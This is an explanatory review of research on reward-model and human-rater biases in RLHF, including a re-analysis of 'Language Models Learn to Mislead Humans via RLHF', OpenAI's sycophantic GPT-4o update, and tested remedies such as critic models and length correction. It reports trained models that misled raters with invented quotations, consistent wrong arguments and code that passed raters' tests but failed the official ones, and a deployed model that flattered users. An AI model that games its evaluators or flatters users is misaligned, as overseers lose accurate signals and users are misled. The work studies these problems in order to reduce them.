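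Replacing the reward model with a general-purpose AI judge might not avoid the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version around 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### An experiment from training to human readers

Wen and colleagues tried to follow the whole process, from human judgements to a trained model and back to human judges. In their first task, reading comprehension, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model by Meta. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments in an earlier study, and the other used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

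Their second task was programming, with a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how their student raters worked by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This rule matched individual students' verdicts nearly as well as the students matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The researchers held a trial, dismissed careless or overly trusting candidates, and kept 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and ten students to judge the programs. Each group judged answers to 250 questions, with three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

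| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' overall error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the reading task, raters accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers after the model was trained, whereas they would have accepted half by tossing a coin. They did this even though they had the story in front of them and earned twice as much for a correct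 verdict.

The raters don't seem to have put less effort into judging the trained model's output. The freelancers used the full three minutes with both models. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Training made the models' errors harder to catch. In the reading task, the starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer. Both models invented quotations, but the trained model's were more relevant. One rater accepted an answer because made-up statistics about the economics of academic publishing supported it. In the programming task, training produced tangled code with fewer separate functions. One of these programs passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting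 model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

The answers became better matched to the raters' ways of checking. A reader who looks for supporting quotations will find some, and a student who runs a few simple tests will see them pass. A lowered standard is again a poor explanation of the result, since the raters were judging only whether answers were correct. Fluency in the narrow sense doesn't explain it either, because the code became less readable.

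When Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, accuracy rose, and raters' false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, raters often said they were unsure, because the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well. The problem in the main experiment therefore seems to come from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

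### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran part of this experiment because they wanted to build on it. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of the questions. Their post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, describes what Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then found in the code.

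The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut each one to a few hundred. The re-analysts used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

In the formula, the reward could give hardly any weight to correctness, because nothing in the reward model's input could establish it. Even if the reward had depended on correctness, the assistant usually had no way to work out the right answer and could raise its score only by arguing better for a guess. The experimenters had built in an extreme version of the case in which raters hardly check.

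The re-analysts then repaired the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to the assistant and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the assistant reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where the original setup had left it at about 50%. (An appendix gives 36% to 70%, possibly because early responses often ran out of room before naming an answer.)

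The new model and the reasoning step might have produced this improvement by themselves, so the re-analysts kept both and again withheld most of the story. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original. Access to the story evidently accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on something about the older model or its prompts.

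The original paper's first author told the re-analysts that the story was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not been given the whole story either. In their reply, the original team argued that a reward model without the story stands in for people who have no time to check a long document. They added that popular training software routinely cuts long inputs and that many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, can't afford to train on very long ones. They accepted that people could debate how unintended the result was, but stood by their description of it.

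The reply is partly reasonable. If a rater can't read a forty-page lease in three minutes, it isn't absurd to imitate that rater with a reward model that never receives the lease. But this setup is more restrictive than the reply suggests. Judges in the earlier work had other aids for checking an argument, and Wen and colleagues' own raters could search the story for three minutes. The reply also does little to justify hiding most of the story from the assistant, since a company that wanted correct answers about leases would try to show its model the lease. An appendix table in the original paper lists the inputs, and the story is not among them, but the paper presents the training as a standard pipeline, and few readers would have guessed how little information the models had.

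The control offers the original team some support, because accuracy on the reading task rose when the reward used true correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the assistant could learn at least something from them, and a better reward would have made some difference even without repairs to the input.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in their work, including that they repaired only one of the three setups and asked no human raters to judge the results. Each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days, which limited what they could try. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did no retraining for programming, and they doubt these limits explain most of the effect.

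The original experiment's results on human raters are largely unaffected. Regardless of how the wrong arguments came about, attentive and well-paid raters accepted about two thirds of them, a much higher share than they accepted of the untrained model's wrong arguments. This is good evidence that raters' checks can fail on text that has come to fit those checks, at least when raters have only three minutes to search a story.

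The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such text when the model has the information to be right. When the model had the full story, answering correctly was the better way to earn reward, even from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The repaired model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether training made those errors more convincing, so errors could have become both rarer and harder to spot.

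### The flattering GPT-4o

The clearest case from a deployed product involved a different kind of feedback. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

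OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account a few days later said that the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

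The clicks in this episode came from users, not from paid raters comparing two responses, so it doesn't prove that human raters teach models to flatter, though people often cite it as proof. A user who clicks has usually written the prompt, may have strong feelings about it, and judges one response without seeing an alternative. Leniency that would cancel out if the user applied it to two answers therefore affects the rating in full, as does the user's wish to hear that they were right.

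OpenAI did not say what the primary signal consisted of. If it came largely from paid raters' choices, the episode suggests that those choices restrained sycophancy, at least compared with the clicks. But the signal may have come from written rules or AI judges instead, in which case the episode is not evidence about paid raters. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the change came from the clicks, because OpenAI altered several things at once and suspected that the model's memory of earlier chats had contributed in some cases.

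The tests before the release show how a bias can pass from training into evaluation. The small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Those results measured whether the model pleased users, so they could hardly reveal that it had become sycophantic. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users' response was positive.

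## Tested ways of reducing the bias

Some remedies help raters notice errors before they choose. Others correct for style after raters have chosen, in the reward model or on a leaderboard. In trials, help with checking has typically raised raters' accuracy by a few percentage points, and sometimes has not raised it at all. Correcting for style can reduce a reward model's bias about length or hedging, but in one experiment it left the trained assistant more confident and less accurate.

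In the formula u = a × correctness + b × polish, helping raters check answers raises a, and correcting for style lowers b. The rater who can hardly check answers and likes polish picked the plain, correct answer only 38% of the time. Removing the effect of polish entirely increases this to 52%, raising a to 1.0 instead increases it to 60%, and doing both increases it to 73%.

### Separate scores

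Wu and Aji replaced the single verdict with three, for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated a separate Elo rating for each. This improved GPT-4's judgements, particularly of accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers had probably failed for different reasons. GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short, correct one even when it had detected the errors. Asking about accuracy separately stops the extra detail from outweighing the errors. The crowdworkers seem to have missed most of the errors, so they had little to report when asked about accuracy. Expert raters catch more errors but cost more.

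Separate scores at least let the developer see the trade-offs that a single choice hides. But raters have to give three verdicts instead of one, and somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

### Time, sources and practice

Giving raters more time to check answers seems an obvious way to reduce the bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and earned $17.50 per question.

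Participants who had no other help finished with 74% accuracy. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting all its answers. On average, the research roughly doubled the odds that participants gave to the correct answer, but it also made them more confident in the model's answers when those answers were wrong. A second group received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4, and finished with 73%. The experiment did not compare 20 minutes with three, so it can't show how much the extra time helped. It does show that raters given plenty of time may still be no more accurate than the model they are checking.

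*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind of different ways to help raters judge whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The main comparison used the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores, on which the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time.

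Raters who could search the web were right 69.3% of the time without the fact-checker and 73.3% of the time when they also saw its search results and quotations. No other combination tested produced a significant overall gain.

When the fact-checker had reached the right verdict, its quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding its reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%. When its verdict was wrong, the quotations did no harm, but adding the reasoning and verdict made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones. An AI's explanation can therefore recreate the original problem, because it gives raters another fluent text to accept without checking.

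The quotations no longer helped in a later round with the same pool of raters. Unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences, a larger gain than any assistance had produced on the difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although weaker raters may have dropped out. In the same round, raters who saw the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were less accurate than raters working alone.

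Practice also makes the study's best result harder to interpret. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and raters with quotations decided the rest. It was 89.3% when the raters had no help, and 87.7% for the AI alone. But the raters with quotations worked later and came from a pool that had already done the task. In the last round, splitting the cases the same way between the AI and unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy, so much of the apparent benefit of the quotations may have come from experience.

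Small changes to the task can also help a little. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. They were right 68% of the time when they had to supply corrections and 66% when they did not. People with a more negative attitude to AI changed more entries, including some that were already correct, but they were more accurate overall. A developer might therefore get more accurate ratings by choosing sceptical raters, though the people in this experiment were not choosing between two responses.

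*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes auditing preference data for the effects of stress on raters. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences might shift together, and checks for disagreement would miss the shift. The paper offers a protocol and a plan for a pilot study but no results, so it is not yet evidence of a bias or of a remedy.

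### Critiques by another model

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it, however persuasive it sounded. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then trained the critic to score well on it.

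CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They wrote more thorough reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. They often deleted some of its comments but added their own less often.

However, CriticGPT reported trivial or imaginary problems much more often than people did, and contractors working with it fell in between. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The researchers could also adjust how many problems the critic listed, but longer lists contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. They did not know which balance would be best for raters.

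The researchers also tested the critic on answers in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating.

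The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the critiques did not necessarily quadruple the number of errors found. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all answers, the same share that the second rater found unaided. Even then, the flags would have shown the developer which answers to recheck.

McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on ratings made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

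A critique gives one side of the case. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Results so far are mixed:

- Jain and colleagues showed some raters two opposing arguments about the same sentence. These raters did no better than those who worked alone.
- In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot before answering. Those who had first read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, but the benefit was not statistically significant. They did noticeably better on questions where the model was wrong. Their stated probabilities were less accurate overall.
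- In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges given matching personas reached 78.5%.
- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a benefit for people, greatest among those who were less confident at the start.

The last result suggests that hearing the other side may do little to reduce this bias, because a rater persuaded by three tidy paragraphs about the boiler may start out quite confident.

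### Correcting for length afterwards

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and it wins 60% of their comparisons. If the length weight is about 0.25, as on Chatbot Arena, the correction subtracts 0.25 from the log-odds of winning, which lowers the win rate to about 54%. Because nobody looks at the answers again, the correction can take away credit for a useful explanation, as the arena's style-controlled leaderboard can.

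Developers can also rebalance the training data so that a feature no longer predicts which response raters chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with edited pairs and had some success for jargon and vagueness. Rebalancing for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model should prefer both correct versions to the incorrect answer.

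An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, preferred the correct answer less often when it was padded. A rater could reasonably mark a correct answer down for padding, but not so much that it scores below a wrong one.

Three of the five reward models came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose annotators could consult search engines and other language models. These three models still had the biases. We can't tell whether the help reduced the biases, because there was no comparison model trained on unassisted choices.

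### Taking length out of the score

Some developers build reward models that separate length from quality. Fein and colleagues do something similar to a finished reward model, without retraining it. A reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. Their method finds the part of the list that changes with length and removes it:

1. Collect pairs of correct answers to the same questions, one concise and one padded.
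2. Run them through the reward model and record the list of numbers, h, that it produces for each answer just before the score.
3. Subtract the average list for concise answers from the average list for padded ones, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
4. For any new response, measure how far its list extends along p, and subtract that amount:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

5. Calculate the score from h_new in the usual way.

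This invented example uses vectors of two numbers instead of thousands. Let p = (0.6, 0.8), and let the reward model's score be the first number in h plus half the second. A concise answer has h = (1.4, 0.2) and scores 1.5. Its padded version has h = (2.0, 1.0) and scores 2.5. The component along p is 1.0 for the concise answer and 2.0 for the padded one. Subtracting that component leaves (0.8, −0.6) for both answers, so both score 0.5 and padding no longer raises the score.

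On the mathematics problems, the method narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in both the older and the newer reward models. The researchers then generated 64 answers to each problem in another set of mathematics problems and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On the general test RewardBench2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this fall acceptable because their statistical test ruled out a loss of five points. That margin is rather generous, since five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the test's leaderboard.

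The same method reduced the penalty for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the correction, each reward model still preferred the direct version on questions it could answer, but preferred the hedged version on those it got wrong. In three of the five reward models, the method also reduced a bias towards answers in particular positions.

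The strength of the correction matters. In a further test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The table shows how strongly the top-scoring label was related to whether the reward model could identify the correct answer, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
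|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Applying the correction at full strength doubled the figure for the first reward model and cut it by more than half for the other two. A reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher can contain information about which answers are right, and the correction removes that information along with the bias.

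The method failed to correct the reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems. All five models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but Fein and colleagues doubt that a simple correction would remove them, because style is hard to separate from content.

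### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one feature of style can lead training to exploit another, because these features tend to occur together.

Suppose half of a model's answers about the boiler are hedged and take 100 tokens, the other half are flat assertions of 60 tokens, and the reward model scores both the same. A developer who wants shorter answers subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every 100 tokens, so the flat assertions score 0.2 more than the hedged answers. With τ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a flat assertion by exp(0.2 / 0.2), or about 2.7, and the share of flat assertions rises from 50% to 73%. The length penalty therefore makes the model's answers more confident as well as shorter, even though neither the raters nor the reward model preferred confidence.

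Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the Skywork reward models. They repeated the training with three levels of length penalty, including none, and four random starting points at each level.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
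| Chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers describe this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Accuracy may have fallen for another reason, since a model that has to be brief might have less room to work out an answer. A developer who looked only at length would have called the penalty a success, as would one who relied on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where accuracy did not change.

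The evidence that a length penalty could push models towards agreeing with users is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic responses, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

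Overcorrection can also be hard to notice. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics problems, selecting answers with one of the corrected reward models lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

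The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The outcome depends on which answers the assistant tends to produce, and these may differ from the fixed set. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward to train an assistant or select among its answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

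None of the 30 published studies of remedies surveyed reports enough to establish success by this standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five is *One Bias After Another*, whose method did worse with one of the five reward models. Another twelve found better results in the assistant's own answers, so their remedies may well have worked, but they did not track the other features. Even a developer who follows the recommendation can only rule out a shift to the features they measured.
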